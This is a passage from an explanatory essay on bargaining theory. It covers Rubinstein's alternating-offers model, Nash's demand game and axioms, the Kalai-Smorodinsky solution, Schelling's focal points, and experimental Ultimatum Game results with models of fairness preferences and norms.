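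When a round costs both players the same amount, backward induction again fails to pick a single split. If the cost is $1 each, Bob accepts whenever Ann asks for at most $1 more than he would leave her in the next round, and Ann accepts whenever Bob leaves her at most $1 less than she would ask for in the next round. Both conditions require only that Ann keep $1 more when she makes the offer than when Bob does, so her share when she makes the offer can be anything from $1 to the whole pot.

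Binmore and Swierzbinski regard backward induction as a discredited description of how people think, but they do not reject Rubinstein's solution. They point out that players also reach this solution if each expects the next round to look like the present one. The two equations for x and y require only that expectation.

### The order of offers and the smallest coin

Ann and Bob might not alternate offers forever. Mao proves that every fixed order in which two players could make offers has exactly one subgame-perfect division. The order greatly affects that division, as the following examples show for a divisible $10 pot and patience of 0.9 on both sides.

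| Who makes the offers | Ann gets |
|---|---|
| Ann | $10.00 |
| Ann, Bob | $1.00 |
| Ann, Bob, Ann | $9.10 |
| Ann, Bob, Ann, Bob | $1.81 |
| Ann, Ann, Bob, Bob, Bob, Ann | $7.80 |
| Ann and Bob in turn, with no last round | $5.26 |

In the short games, the player who makes the last offer takes most of the pot. Ann's share falls from $10 to $1 if Bob can make one counteroffer, but rises to $9.10 if she can then make another offer. This advantage declines as alternating rounds are added, because the last round becomes too distant to be worth waiting for.

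This decline depends on a perfectly divisible pot. Van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989), in *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit*, studied a pot that the players can divide only into whole units. They found that Rubinstein's division is no longer unique if the players can make offers quickly enough.

Suppose the ten-dollar pot can be divided only into whole dollars, both players have patience 0.95, and each again insists on $5. The smallest increase Ann can ask for is a whole dollar. If she asks for $6, Bob can take $4 now or wait one round for $5, which is worth $4.75 to him. He waits, so his threat to refuse is credible. The same argument works for every other split, including those in which one player gets everything, whenever both players prefer the whole pot one round later to one unit less now. Here that means patience above 0.9.

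A dollar is a large unit for a ten-dollar pot, but a one-cent unit can have the same effect on much larger pots. Van Damme and colleagues calculate that, with 10% annual interest and one-minute rounds, every division of $50,000 is subgame-perfect. The same holds for pots of up to $36.50 with one-day rounds, and for pots of more than $3 million with one-second rounds.

Even an immediate deal is no longer certain. Because every split is subgame-perfect, a long delay can also be an equilibrium if both players expect that whoever deviates from it will get nothing from then on.

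Making the last offer also regains its full advantage when offers are in whole dollars and patience is 0.95. If Bob makes the final offer after a fixed number of rounds, he gets at least $9 in that round. In the round before, that prospect is worth at least $8.55 to him, so he refuses $8 and Ann gets at most $1. One round earlier, Ann's prospects are worth at most 95 cents, so she accepts $1 and Bob again gets at least $9. The same reasoning applies back to the opening round, whether there are ten rounds or a million. But if there is no final round, any split is possible.

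If we instead hold the length of a round fixed and make the coin ever smaller, the possible splits converge on Rubinstein's. Van Damme and colleagues conclude that his model is unbalanced because it includes one very weak influence, the interest lost during a single round, but leaves out another, the size of a coin. They doubt that either has much effect on real bargainers. If they are right, we seem to have little reason to trust a prediction that depends on which of the two we include.

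Commitment can change Rubinstein's result too. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both players visibly commit to a share before each round, for the length of that round, at a small cost that rises with the share. As the number of rounds grows and the cost approaches zero, each player gets the share the other would get in Rubinstein's game. If both players have patience of 0.9, Ann gets $4.74 and Bob gets $5.26, although Ann still makes the first offer.

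### Two proposers and one responder

The responder can also do well without patience, a vow or a counteroffer. In another of the LessWrong post's variations, two proposers each make an offer from the $100 pot, and the responder accepts one offer or neither. A responder who wants only money takes the higher offer.

Suppose both proposers offer $1 and the responder tosses a coin between equal offers. Each proposer expects to earn $49.50. But either could offer $2 instead, win for certain, and keep $98. The other would then want to offer $3. The post follows this competition up to $99, where each proposer has an even chance of keeping $1. Raising an offer to $100 would leave the proposer nothing, and lowering it would lose the deal.

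When offers must be in whole dollars, there is again more than one equilibrium. If both proposers offer $98, each expects to earn half of $2. Raising the offer to $99 would earn $1 for certain, which is no better, so $98 from both is an equilibrium. An offer of $100 from both is also an equilibrium, since neither can earn anything by offering less. Offers of $97 are not, because each proposer expects $1.50 and could earn $2 by offering $98. The responder therefore gets at least $98 of the $100.

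The two proposers would gain by agreeing to keep their offers low, but each would then be tempted to offer slightly more than the other. As the post points out, this puts them in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Competition alone doesn't produce this result. Suppose the responder accepts only an offer of exactly $50, and both proposers offer $50. Neither proposer can gain by changing the offer, because the responder would refuse any other amount, and the responder can't gain by refusing $50. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't subgame perfect, because the responder would take $51 if a proposer offered it.

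### Whether the theory or the rules select the split

Subgame perfection narrows the prediction for the ten-dollar game from eleven possible splits to two, which someone who knew only the rules could not have done.

But under the same test, the responder gets almost nothing when he faces a single final offer, and almost everything when he can bind himself first or when two proposers compete. Mao proves more generally that if the two players' patience adds up to at least 1, then for any division of a perfectly divisible pot, some order of offers makes that division the subgame-perfect one. Anyone who could choose the order could therefore choose the split. If their patience adds up to less than 1, almost no division can be reached by choosing the order, because impatient players care too little about later rounds for the order to matter much.

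We can use backward induction to work out what follows from a set of rules, but the rules determine which player the result favours. In the basic game, the proposer does well because the rules don't allow the responder to make a counteroffer.

This matters less where the procedure really is fixed. A store that prices a tin of soup does not expect a counteroffer, and an experimenter can forbid one. In these settings it is fair to take the rules as given and credit the theory with the prediction, as long as its assumptions about payoffs and knowledge also hold.

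Usher argues that bargaining theories usually get a definite answer by assuming either a shared sense of fairness or an imposed procedure, and that both are far from what negotiators do. Usher thinks that finding an equilibrium in such a model doesn't justify confidence about the terms of a real bargain, or even about whether the parties will reach one.

The buyer and seller of the used car have no rule about who makes the last offer. Each wants to make it, and each wants to be the one who can credibly refuse to concede. Mao notes that bargainers sometimes negotiate the procedure before the deal. If each procedure leads to a different price, choosing a procedure amounts to choosing a price, so the buyer and seller disagree about the procedure too. We could apply backward induction to that earlier negotiation, but only after someone had decided who makes the last offer in it.

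## Formulas and focal points that name a single split

Suppose the buyer and seller of the used car agree to rules that give neither the last word. Each keeps a current offer on record, both can change their offers as often as they like, and bargaining ends at midnight. Schelling points out that changing an offer takes time, so there is a last moment when either can do it. Neither can respond to what the other does at that moment. If they haven't agreed by then, they will have to name their final terms simultaneously, however long they have talked.

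### Two demands at once

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, studied a demand game as the last stage of a model of negotiation. Suppose Ann and Bob each write down how much of $10 they want, without seeing what the other writes. If the two demands add up to $10 or less, each player gets what they asked for, and nobody gets the remainder. If the demands add up to more than $10, both players get nothing.

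If Ann demands $7 and Bob demands $3, neither can gain by changing alone. Asking for more would make the demands incompatible, and asking for less would give money away. The same is true of every pair of demands that adds up to $10, so in whole dollars there are eleven equilibria that divide the pot. In a twelfth, both demand $10 and get nothing.

Backward induction can't eliminate any of these equilibria, because neither player sees the other's demand before choosing. The only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame-perfect. Ruling out weakly dominated strategies was enough to give the proposer nearly everything in the Ultimatum Game, but here it eliminates only the two extreme demands. A demand of $0 is weakly dominated, and a demand of $10 becomes weakly dominated once both players rule out $0. Every demand from $1 to $9 survives, because each is the only best reply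 to some demand by the other player.

### A slightly uncertain pot

Nash proposed to choose among these equilibria by changing the game slightly. Suppose the players aren't quite sure how large the pot is, so demands totaling a little more than $10 might still fit. If Ann demands x and Bob demands y, the chance h that their demands fit falls smoothly as x + y rises. Ann's expected payoff is then x × h, and Bob's is y × h.

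When Ann asks for another cent, she gains a cent if the demands fit but makes it less likely that they will. At her best demand, x, the two effects cancel, which gives the first-order condition h + x × h′ = 0, where h is the chance that the demands fit and h′ is the rate at which that chance changes as the total rises. So x = −h/h′. The same condition for Bob's demand, y, is y = −h/h′, so x = y.

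For example, suppose that any total up to $10 is certain to fit, $11 has a 37% chance of fitting, and $12 has a 2% chance, with a smooth curve between these points. In equilibrium, Ann and Bob each demand about $5.05, and their demands fit 99% of the time. If Ann demanded $8.08 and Bob $2.02 instead, the total would be the same, and an extra cent from either would reduce the chance of a deal by about 0.2%. That cent would raise Bob's demand by 0.5% but Ann's by only 0.12%, so Bob would ask for more and Ann for less. As the uncertainty shrinks, the equilibrium demands approach $5 each.

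When the players' utilities are not simply money, the same reasoning leads to the split with the largest product of gains. Let u and v be the utilities that Ann and Bob demand. Ann chooses u to maximise u × h. She can't affect v, so the same choice also maximises u × v × h. Bob's choice of v maximises u × v × h for the same reason. As the uncertainty disappears, the highest value of u × v × h approaches the largest product u × v that the pot allows.

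The shape of the uncertainty matters, however. If the pot is equally likely to be any size from $9.90 to $10.10, the chance that the demands fit starts to fall abruptly once their total passes $9.90. Demands of $8 and $1.90 are then an equilibrium, as is any other pair that adds up to $9.90 and gives each player at least 20 cents. Nash claims that only the split with the largest product survives every way of smoothing the game within a broad class.

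Duman and Trockel show in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (2020) that this result depends on treating the two players alike. They let the penalty for excessive demands reduce one player's expected payoff faster than the other's. To select $8 for Ann and $2 for Bob, we can raise h to the power 0.625 in Ann's payoff and to the power 2.5 in Bob's. Where h is 90%, Ann then counts on a 94% chance and Bob on a 77% chance. With other powers, the same method selects any other split that gives both players something. Each split is as stable under its own smoothing as the equal split is under Nash's.

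If Ann and Bob have the same information about a single pot, it is reasonable to give them the same h, which makes Nash's argument somewhat persuasive. But when both players know the pot is $10, there is no uncertainty, and all eleven splits are still equilibria. Duman and Trockel quote a similar early objection from Luce and Raiffa, who accepted Nash's mathematics but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant."

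### Nash's axioms and the one in dispute

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, had already arrived at the largest product without modeling moves. He asked what conditions an agreement between two rational, fully informed and equally skilled bargainers should satisfy. These conditions, or axioms, refer only to the pairs of utilities that the players can reach, including by lottery, and to the disagreement point, which he set at zero. The demand game and the Ultimatum Game have the same possible splits and the same disagreement point, so his formula gives the same answer for both, whoever moves last.

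Nash's axioms come to four conditions:

- Efficiency: the players don't choose an outcome if another would make both better off.
- Symmetry: if the two players' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Scale: multiplying all of one player's utilities by a positive number doesn't change the agreement.
- Independence: if the players would agree on some outcome from a large set of options, they also agree on it when some of the other options disappear.

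Only one rule satisfies all four, and it selects the outcome with the largest product of gains.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different solution by changing the axioms. Their rule finds the most that each player could gain without leaving the other worse off than with no deal, then gives both players the largest possible equal fraction of their respective maximums. As Rachmilevitch explains in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, the two solutions share the first three conditions, but Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence with monotonicity. Roughly, monotonicity requires that a player not lose when new options let him get at least as much as before at every level of the other player's gain, provided the other player's maximum stays the same.

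Suppose Ann and Bob are splitting $10 and want only money. Both formulas give them $5 each. If a law then forbids Ann to take more than $5, Nash's formula still gives them $5 each, because the law removes only splits that the formula had not chosen. Kalai and Smorodinsky's formula now gives each of them two thirds of their own maximum, which is $5 for Ann and still $10 for Bob, so Ann gets $3.33 and Bob gets $6.67.

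Nash defends independence by saying that if two people consider a bargain fair when every option is open, they should be willing to agree in advance to ignore the other options. One can object that options nobody takes may still support a player's claim. For example, the law stops Ann from answering Bob's demand for $9 with a demand for $9 of her own.

Nash's formula can give a player less even when the possible outcomes improve for him. Suppose Ann and Bob can have 75 units of utility each, or 100 for either one and nothing for the other, or any lottery over these outcomes. Nash's formula gives them 75 each. Now add an outcome that gives Ann 100 and Bob 70. For any amount Ann might get, Bob can have at least as much as before, and usually more. But the new outcome has the largest product of utilities, so Nash's formula selects it and Bob gets 70 instead of 75. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's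 rule, both rise from 75 to about 77.

A person can reject either axiom without making an error in reasoning. They express different views about which options should count.

### One pot, four answers

Both formulas choose an equal split when the players value money in the same simple way. To see them differ, suppose the pot is 1 and the responder receives r. The proposer's utility is the money she keeps, 1 − r, and the responder's is √r. Since utilities describe preferences over gambles, the square root means the responder dislikes risk. A quarter of the pot for certain is worth as much to him as an even chance of getting all of it.

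Nash's formula maximises (1 − r) × √r. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − r = 2r, so the responder gets one third. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, both players must reach the same utility because each has a maximum utility of 1, so 1 − r = √r and the responder gets about 0.38. A third rule maximises total utility, 1 − r + √r, and gives the responder one quarter. Dividing the money equally gives him one half.

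| Rule | Responder's share | Proposer's utility | Responder's utility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total utility | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | **1.25** | 0.375 |
| Nash | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 1.24 | **0.385** |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 0.382 |
| Equal money | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.21 | 0.354 |

With a ten-dollar pot divisible into cents, the responder would get $2.50, $3.33, $3.82 or $5, each of which is an equilibrium split.

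Nash's formula gives the responder less than half because he dislikes risk. An extra dollar adds less to his utility when he already has several, so moving a dollar from him to the proposer can raise the product of the two players' utility gains. Someone who thinks a cautious person deserves as much money as a bold one will reject this result, even if they find each of Nash's axioms plausible.

If the responder instead values money linearly, as the proposer does, his utility is r. The product r × (1 − r) is largest at one half, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's condition, 1 − r = r, also gives one half, so both formulas now agree with equal division. Total utility is (1 − r) + r = 1 for every split, so, as in the ten-dollar game, maximising it does not single out a split.

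### Utilities have no common unit

The table's answer of one quarter depends on how we scale the responder's utility. Nash notes that even after we set a player's utility from disagreement at zero, we can multiply all his other utilities by any positive number without changing the preferences they describe. So we could write the responder's utility as 2√r instead of √r, and he would make the same choices, including choices between gambles. But the total, 1 − r + 2√r, is now largest at r = 1. The rule therefore gives him the whole pot instead of a quarter of it, only because we measured his utility in smaller units.

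Equal gains have the same problem. With √r, the two players' gains are equal when the responder gets 0.38 of the pot, and with 2√r they are equal when he gets 0.17. Saying that one player gains as much as the other has no meaning until we choose a scale for each. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule counts each player's best possible gain as one unit, while equal division measures both gains in dollars.

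Nash's proof uses this freedom. Suppose the responder's utility is about 1.155 × √r. If he gets one third of the pot, each player gains 2/3, and no other split gives a total above 4/3. If the players could instead reach every pair of utilities with a total of at most 4/3, their positions would be interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency would give them 2/3 each. By the independence axiom, removing the imaginary options doesn't change the solution, so it is also the solution for the real pot. In general, the Nash solution is the outcome that, on some choice of scales, both equalises the gains and maximises their total.

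One might instead choose a scale for measuring each person's gains and then maximise the total. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, argues against this method because it can leave someone worse off than they would be with no agreement. In an example from Nash, Bill owns a book, whip, ball, bat and box, and Jack owns a pen, toy, knife and hat. Under Nash's formula, Bill trades everything but the box for everything but the hat. Bill gains 12 units on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, but the scales are separate, so this doesn't mean that Bill gains more. If we multiply Jack's numbers by 20, Nash's trade stays the same, but maximising the total now requires Bill to give Jack all five of his goods for nothing.

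*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a forum post, suggests using money as the common unit. In its example, Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens, which are worth a cent each to Alice and $10 million each to Bob. Without payments, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give them 50 tokens each. If they can also pay each other, their total gain is far larger when Bob takes all the tokens and they divide the $1 billion the tokens are worth to him. Both solutions then give each of them $500 million.

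One commenter objects that the proposal gives no weight to Bob's greater ability to turn tokens into money. Another objects that utility is still private and can't be compared between people. The proposal gives a definite answer when both people value money linearly, but not in the square-root example, where the responder doesn't.

The scale axiom is also a poor description of how people bargain. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, review experiments in which two players divided 100 lottery tickets, each giving its owner a 1% chance of a personal cash prize. Nash's formula gives them 50 tickets each, however large the two prizes are, because the size of a prize only changes the scale of its owner's utility. Players who knew only their own prize often agreed on 50 each. When both players knew both prizes, they often equalised their expected earnings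 instead. With prizes of $5 and $20, for example, the player with the smaller prize would get 80 tickets.

### Splits that stand out

Schelling thought that players could settle on a split by finding one that each expects the other to expect, without deriving it from their utilities. He called such an outcome a focal point. It might stand out because it is symmetrical, earlier bargainers chose it, or somebody happened to mention it.

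Schelling tried out his idea of focal points informally by giving people a demand game with $100. Of 40 respondents, 36 claimed $50. This result fits his account, but it also fits Nash's formula, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and a preference for fairness.

His tax problem separates these explanations better. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 have to pay $25 in tax between them. Each writes down a contribution without consulting the other, and if the contributions total less than $25, each has to pay the full $25. This is equivalent to charging them $25 each and letting them divide a $25 refund in a demand game. Five of the six people given the higher income and seven of the ten given the lower one divided the tax $15 and $10, in proportion to income, rather than equally. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people chose an equal split.

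The income figures changed what each person expected the other to write but not the money at stake for each possible answer, so a formula that uses only the money payoffs gives the same result for both versions. Even if a dollar is worth less to the richer person, that difference in utility doesn't explain why irrelevant details would bring back the equal split. However, the samples were very small, and Schelling himself called his respondents unscientific.

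In another problem, a person who lost $16 and the person who found it had to write compatible claims after a mediator suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder. All 15 respondents followed the suggestion. The mediator had no power to enforce it, but it was the only specific proposal that each side could expect the other to choose.

Schelling used this idea to question the symmetry axiom. Suppose two players with interchangeable positions agree on $80 for A and $20 for B. B expected A to insist on $80, A expected B to accept $20, and both were right. Schelling found no mistake in B's choice, since insisting on $50 would have left them with no deal. We could define rational players as those who choose symmetrical outcomes, but then symmetry would be an assumption and not a consequence of rationality.

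On this view, the formulas can also be focal points, especially for people who know them. Two game theorists might both demand what Nash's formula gives them because each expects the other to think of it. Schelling treats the smoothing argument the same way. Players who need a way to pick one equilibrium can imagine that the size of the pot is slightly uncertain, though logic doesn't require them to. Treutlein similarly suggests the Nash solution could be a focal point for agents who have to compromise without communicating.

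Later experiments show that focal points become much weaker when people disagree about which outcome they want. In one study that Isoni and colleagues describe, two players had to choose the same option, X or Y, to earn anything. When both options paid each player $5, 76% chose X, so two randomly paired players would match 64% of the time. The experimenters then made one option pay $5 to the first player and $5.10 to the second, and the other option the reverse. The matching rate fell to 38%, below the 50% expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

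Schelling also expected focal points to matter when people can talk. In an experiment by Isoni and colleagues, pairs had 90 seconds to make and revise visible claims on objects of different values. The players' first priority was to divide up all the objects, and their second was to make their shares as equal as possible. The position of the objects on the screen influenced who got the larger share mainly when several agreements met these two aims equally well.

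### When different answers seem obvious

A focal point works only if both players notice the same one. In the square-root example, suppose the proposer and responder play the demand game for $10, with demands in whole cents. The proposer thinks Nash's formula is obvious and demands $6.67, while the responder thinks Kalai and Smorodinsky's is obvious and demands $3.82. Their demands exceed the pot by 49 cents, so both get nothing. If each uses the other's formula instead, she demands $6.18 and he demands $3.33, and they leave 49 cents unclaimed.

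If each player can use any of the four rules in the table, there are sixteen combinations. The two demands add up to exactly the pot in four of them, fall short of it in six and exceed it in six. They exceed it when each player's own rule gives that player more than the other player's rule would. Bargainers who find the principle that favours them more convincing will therefore fail to agree whenever their principles differ. A proposer and responder in the Ultimatum Game will also fail to agree if the proposer offers the $3.33 that Nash's formula gives and the responder thinks only an equal split is acceptable. Artificial agents can have the same conflict if their designers build them on different fairness formulas.

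Mehta, Starmer and Sugden produced such a conflict with playing cards in a 1992 experiment that Isoni and colleagues review. Two players held four aces between them and could divide £10 by pooling them. When each had two aces, 95% demanded £5. When one had three and the other had one, they could divide the money equally or in proportion to their aces. Among players with one ace, 48% demanded £5 and 33% demanded £2.50. Among those with three, 52% demanded £5, 24% demanded £6 and 12% demanded £7.50. If we paired these players at random, at least 17% of pairs would fail to agree because the player with one ace demanded £5 and the other demanded £6 or £7.50.

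People who can talk might split the difference between their formulas, which Schelling says happens often in real negotiations. But the midpoint depends on which formulas they argue for. If the responder argues for equal money and the proposer argues for Nash's formula, splitting the difference gives the responder about $4.17. If the proposer argues for the largest total utility, the responder gets $3.75. The proposer therefore has a reason to argue for the largest total utility even if she finds Nash's formula more convincing.

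Schelling thought that much of a bargainer's skill might lie in this earlier contest over what seems relevant. A negotiator can try to frame the problem so that the obvious answer is close to the one she wants. If that fails, she can add enough competing facts and definitions that no answer seems obvious. Experimenters can also influence which answer people expect by training them toward one before they bargain.

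## What people offer and reject in experiments

In the Cologne experiment, seven of the 21 proposers offered half the pot, the most common offer. The average offer was 37%, as Falk reports in *Experimental and behavioral economics*. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) report in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* that two of the 21 responders, just under 10%, refused, one of them turning down 1.20 marks out of 4. When the students played again a week later, only two proposers offered half and the average fell to 32%, slightly closer to the backward-induction prediction, but five responders refused.

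Oosterbeek and colleagues combined this experiment with others, for a total of 75 results from 37 papers. The median pot was $10. Proposers offered 40.4% on average, and responders refused 16.2% of offers. The results varied a lot, especially for responders. The average offer ranged from 26% in one group to 58% in another, and the refusal rate from zero to 40%.

Part of that variation comes from how experimenters ask the question. Some show the responder an offer and record his answer, while others ask him in advance for his acceptance threshold. Holding the size of the offer and other features of the experiment constant, asking for thresholds raised the refusal rate by about 13 percentage points. So we can't treat people's thresholds as independent of how we measure them.

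### The same offer in two groups

CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students* describes an experiment with farmers in Kenya and students in the United States, which Joseph Henrich and colleagues published in 2006. Proposers could offer up to half the pot in steps of 10%. The table applies the refusal rates to a ten-dollar pot and adds what a proposer would earn on average from each offer. A $3 offer to a farmer has a 52% chance of leaving the proposer with $7, or $3.64 on average.

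| Offer | Farmers refusing | Proposer's average earnings | Students refusing | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | $0 | 100% | $0 |
| $1 | 100% | $0 | 40% | $5.40 |
| $2 | 90% | $0.80 | 35% | $5.20 |
| $3 | 48% | $3.64 | 15% | **$5.95** |
| $4 | 4% | **$5.76** | 10% | $5.40 |
| $5 | 0% | $5.00 | 0% | $5.00 |

A proposer who wants only money should offer $4 (40%) to a farmer and $3 (30%) to a student. These were also the most common offers, made by about half of the farmers and about a third of the students. The proposers in both groups may therefore have been selfish and good at predicting which offers would be accepted. But CORE Econ warns that the farmers who made offers may have shared the responders' dislike of unequal splits, since both came from the same population.

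The two groups also differ in how much a proposer loses by making a bad offer. Offering a farmer $3 instead of $4 loses the proposer $2.12 on average. Among students, every offer from $1 to $5 earns within a dollar of the best one, so a proposer would need a lot of experience to notice which is best. About a fifth of the student proposers offered nothing, which no student would accept.

The rules and the money were the same for both groups, so neither can explain why the farmers refused $2 far more often. Nationality is a poor explanation too. When the researchers ran the experiment in rural Missouri, responders were even more likely than the Kenyan farmers to refuse low offers, and almost every proposer offered half. Oosterbeek and colleagues raise a similar doubt about comparisons between countries, which usually sample only one city in each country. One such study found higher offers in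 the United States than in Japan, and another found the reverse.

### Two explanations for refusing money

One explanation is that responders want something besides money. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple way to write this down. If a player gets x and the other player gets y, the first player's utility is

x − α × (y − x) if the other gets more,

x − β × (x − y) if the other gets less.

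Here α measures how much the player minds being behind, which can be called envy, and β measures how much the player minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no greater than α and is below 1. After a refusal both players have nothing, so there is no inequality and the utility is zero.

If a responder accepts an offer of x dollars, where x is less than 5, the proposer keeps 10 − x, and the offer is worth x − α × (10 − 2x) to the responder. He accepts if this is at least zero, so x must be at least 10α / (1 + 2α). With α = 1, the lowest offer he accepts is $3.33, or $4 in whole dollars. He refuses $3 because it is worth 3 − 4 = −1 to him, and accepts $4 because it is worth 4 − 2 = 2. With α = 0.5, the lowest offer he accepts is $2.50, or $3 in whole dollars. However large α is, he never requires more than half.

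By backward induction, a proposer who wants only money and knows that the responder has α = 1 offers $4. On this view, groups behave differently because their members have different values of α, so most of the farmers would have to be more envious than most of the students.

This rules out some equilibria but leaves more than one. Suppose that both players have α = 1 and a β below one half. The responder would rather have no deal than accept $3, so the equilibria with offers of $3 or less disappear. The proposer would also rather have no deal than keep $3, which rules out offers of $7 or more. But she would still offer $6 to a responder who refused anything less, because keeping $4 is worth 4 − 2 = 2 to her and no deal is worth zero. Offers of $4, $5 and $6 are therefore all Nash equilibria. Only $4 is subgame-perfect, because a responder with these preferences would accept $4 even if he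 had threatened to refuse anything below $6.

The other explanation, from Binmore and Swierzbinski, is that people bring a norm from everyday life, which picks one of the game's many equilibria. They think people drop the norm if the laboratory game gives them enough reason and time. In most games, players do drift towards an equilibrium calculated with money payoffs. In the Ultimatum Game, players hardly drift at all. Binmore and Swierzbinski think this is because players start at or near an equilibrium, so there is little to push them away. They support this with simulations in which leaving such a starting point takes thousands of rounds.

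They also argue that if people do care about others' payoffs, a small amount of caring is often enough to explain the data. That may be true of offers, but it is harder to believe about the farmers, nearly half of whom would refuse $3 from a $10 pot. They could be following a norm of refusing such offers, but a player who mostly wants money should notice that following it costs him $3.

### Refusals that depend on more than the split

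The two explanations make different predictions when the offer stays the same but other circumstances change. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) varied what else the proposer could have offered. Responders accepted a split of eight for the proposer and two for themselves far more often when the proposer had no fairer option than when she could have offered an equal split.

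Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't produce this difference. Accepting $2 gives the responder 2 − 6α, so he refuses if α is more than one third and accepts if it is less. The calculation doesn't include what the proposer could have offered instead, so the refusal rate should be the same in both cases. Falk and colleagues conclude that models based only on the distribution of money cannot fully describe how people retaliate.

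A broader account of preferences still fits the result, because a responder may want to punish a proposer who chose to be greedy but not one who had no choice. The result also fits a norm that proposers should offer half if they can, since a proposer who can't hasn't broken it. It would even fit a responder who refuses in order to influence what people offer him, since a proposer with no choice can't be influenced.

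Charness and Rabin also found that their subjects were more willing to make sacrifices to raise everyone's payoffs, especially the lowest, than to reduce inequality. Someone who only wanted to raise payoffs would never refuse a positive offer, because refusing leaves both players with nothing. But the subjects also became less willing to sacrifice for a fair outcome when others wouldn't, and sometimes punished unfair behaviour. Refusals in the Ultimatum Game are easier to explain as this kind of punishment.

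The formula also ignores the size of the pot. With α = 1, the lowest acceptable offer is a third of the pot whether the pot is $10 or $10,000. In Oosterbeek and colleagues' data, people refused less often as the pot grew. Again with the size of the offer held constant, the refusal rate fell by about one percentage point each time the pot grew by 1% of a country's yearly income per person. The largest pot was nearly 18% of that income. Responders seem to weigh the money against something whose value to them doesn't grow in proportion to the pot. Offers changed much less, by under six percentage points between the smallest pot and the largest.

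CORE Econ reports that responders in Papua New Guinea commonly turned down offers of more than half the pot, and suggests that they disliked inequality even in their own favour or didn't want to owe a debt for a large gift. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the first reason can't explain a refusal if β is below 1, because accepting $8 is worth 8 − 6β, which is then more than the zero from refusing. The second reason depends on a custom about gifts from outside the experiment.

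Preferences explain the effect of competition between responders better than norms do. In an experiment by Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr that CORE Econ describes, a proposer made one offer to two responders. If both accepted, chance decided which of them got the deal. Individual responders refused less often than when they were alone, and the average accepted offer fell from 43% of the pot to 26%. Suppose an envious responder refuses $2 from a $10 pot and the other responder takes it. The proposer still keeps $8, so the envious responder has given up his chance of $2 and is further behind the proposer than if he had got it. His preferences haven't changed, but refusing no longer leaves him and the proposer equal. A person who followed a rule against low offers would refuse in both games. To explain the result by norms, we would have to suppose that people have a separate rule for competition.

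### Paying players by rank

Responders might also refuse an offer because they haven't worked out that accepting always pays more. Andreoni and Blanchard (2006), in *Testing subgame perfection apart from fairness in ultimatum games*, tried to separate this mistake from a concern for fairness by changing how they paid participants.

The experimenters recruited 120 people, who made one decision a day for ten days. Proposers chose how many of 100 tokens to offer, and responders chose a threshold, the smallest offer they would accept. In the standard game, the experimenters matched each player with a new partner every day and paid five cents for each token earned. In the round robin version, they compared each proposer's offer with the thresholds of all ten responders in her group, and each player received the average of the ten results.

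The third version, the tournament, scored players as in the round robin but paid them by rank. The ten responders competed only with one another, as did the ten proposers. The best score in each role earned $5 and the worst earned nothing. The total paid to each group was fixed, so neither a low offer nor a refusal changed what the responders or the proposers earned as a group. Refusing an offer only lowered the responder's own score. A player who understood this had no fairness reason to refuse any offer.

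In the standard game and the round robin, responders' acceptance thresholds averaged about 20% of the tokens and showed no trend over the ten days. In the tournament they started at about the same level but fell to around 10% by the last day. Andreoni and Blanchard conclude that, by the final round, fairness accounts for about half of the responders' departure from the subgame-perfect threshold and imperfect learning for the rest.

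This is evidence against the idea that thresholds stay high only because people learn slowly. Responders in the round robin also had ten days to discover that accepting everything pays best, but their thresholds didn't fall. But removing the reason for fairness made almost no difference during the first five days, so preferences alone can't explain how people play at first. Even on the tournament's best day, only 40% of responders in one session had a threshold of zero or one token.

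The division into halves is less secure. The half that Andreoni and Blanchard assign to learning is whatever remained in the tournament, which would include any habit of refusing low offers. The tournament also made mistakes more expensive. A responder who refuses one offer of 15 tokens and accepts the other nine lowers his average in the round robin by 1.5 tokens, or 7.5 cents. In the tournament, the same refusal can drop him a place in the ranking, which loses him at least 50 cents. Some of the fall in thresholds may therefore come from stronger incentives to learn rather than from the absence of fairness.

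Offers can follow thresholds only loosely. In the first session of the tournament, the average offer fell to 19.8%. In the second, it was 49.8% on the last day, although thresholds averaged only 10.4%. Andreoni and Blanchard point out that thresholds varied much more between responders in the second session. Proposers who offered less could easily face an unusually demanding responder, who would refuse an offer that the average responder would take. The offer that earned most also changed from day to day.

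Mistakes by people who want only money do not seem to explain all refusals, even though a responder who refuses $1 loses only a dollar and so has little reason to be careful. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) tested this explanation using a model in which players choose better-paying actions more often but not always. If a responder decides after seeing an offer, the model predicts that he accepts $0 half the time, since both answers pay the same, and accepts any positive offer more than half the time. In pooled data from eleven studies, people accepted offers of zero significantly less than half the time and refused a range of low but positive offers more often than they accepted them.

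When responders choose in advance the lowest offer they will accept, a model of random mistakes about money predicts that zero is the most common threshold and that each higher one is rarer. But in data from eight other studies, fewer people chose a threshold below a quarter of the pot than one between a quarter and a half. A preference for refusing unfair offers could produce that pattern, and so could a norm that puts the lowest decent offer somewhere below half. Akdeniz and van Veelen favour the preference, but their test rules out only the random mistakes.

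### Practice against a computer

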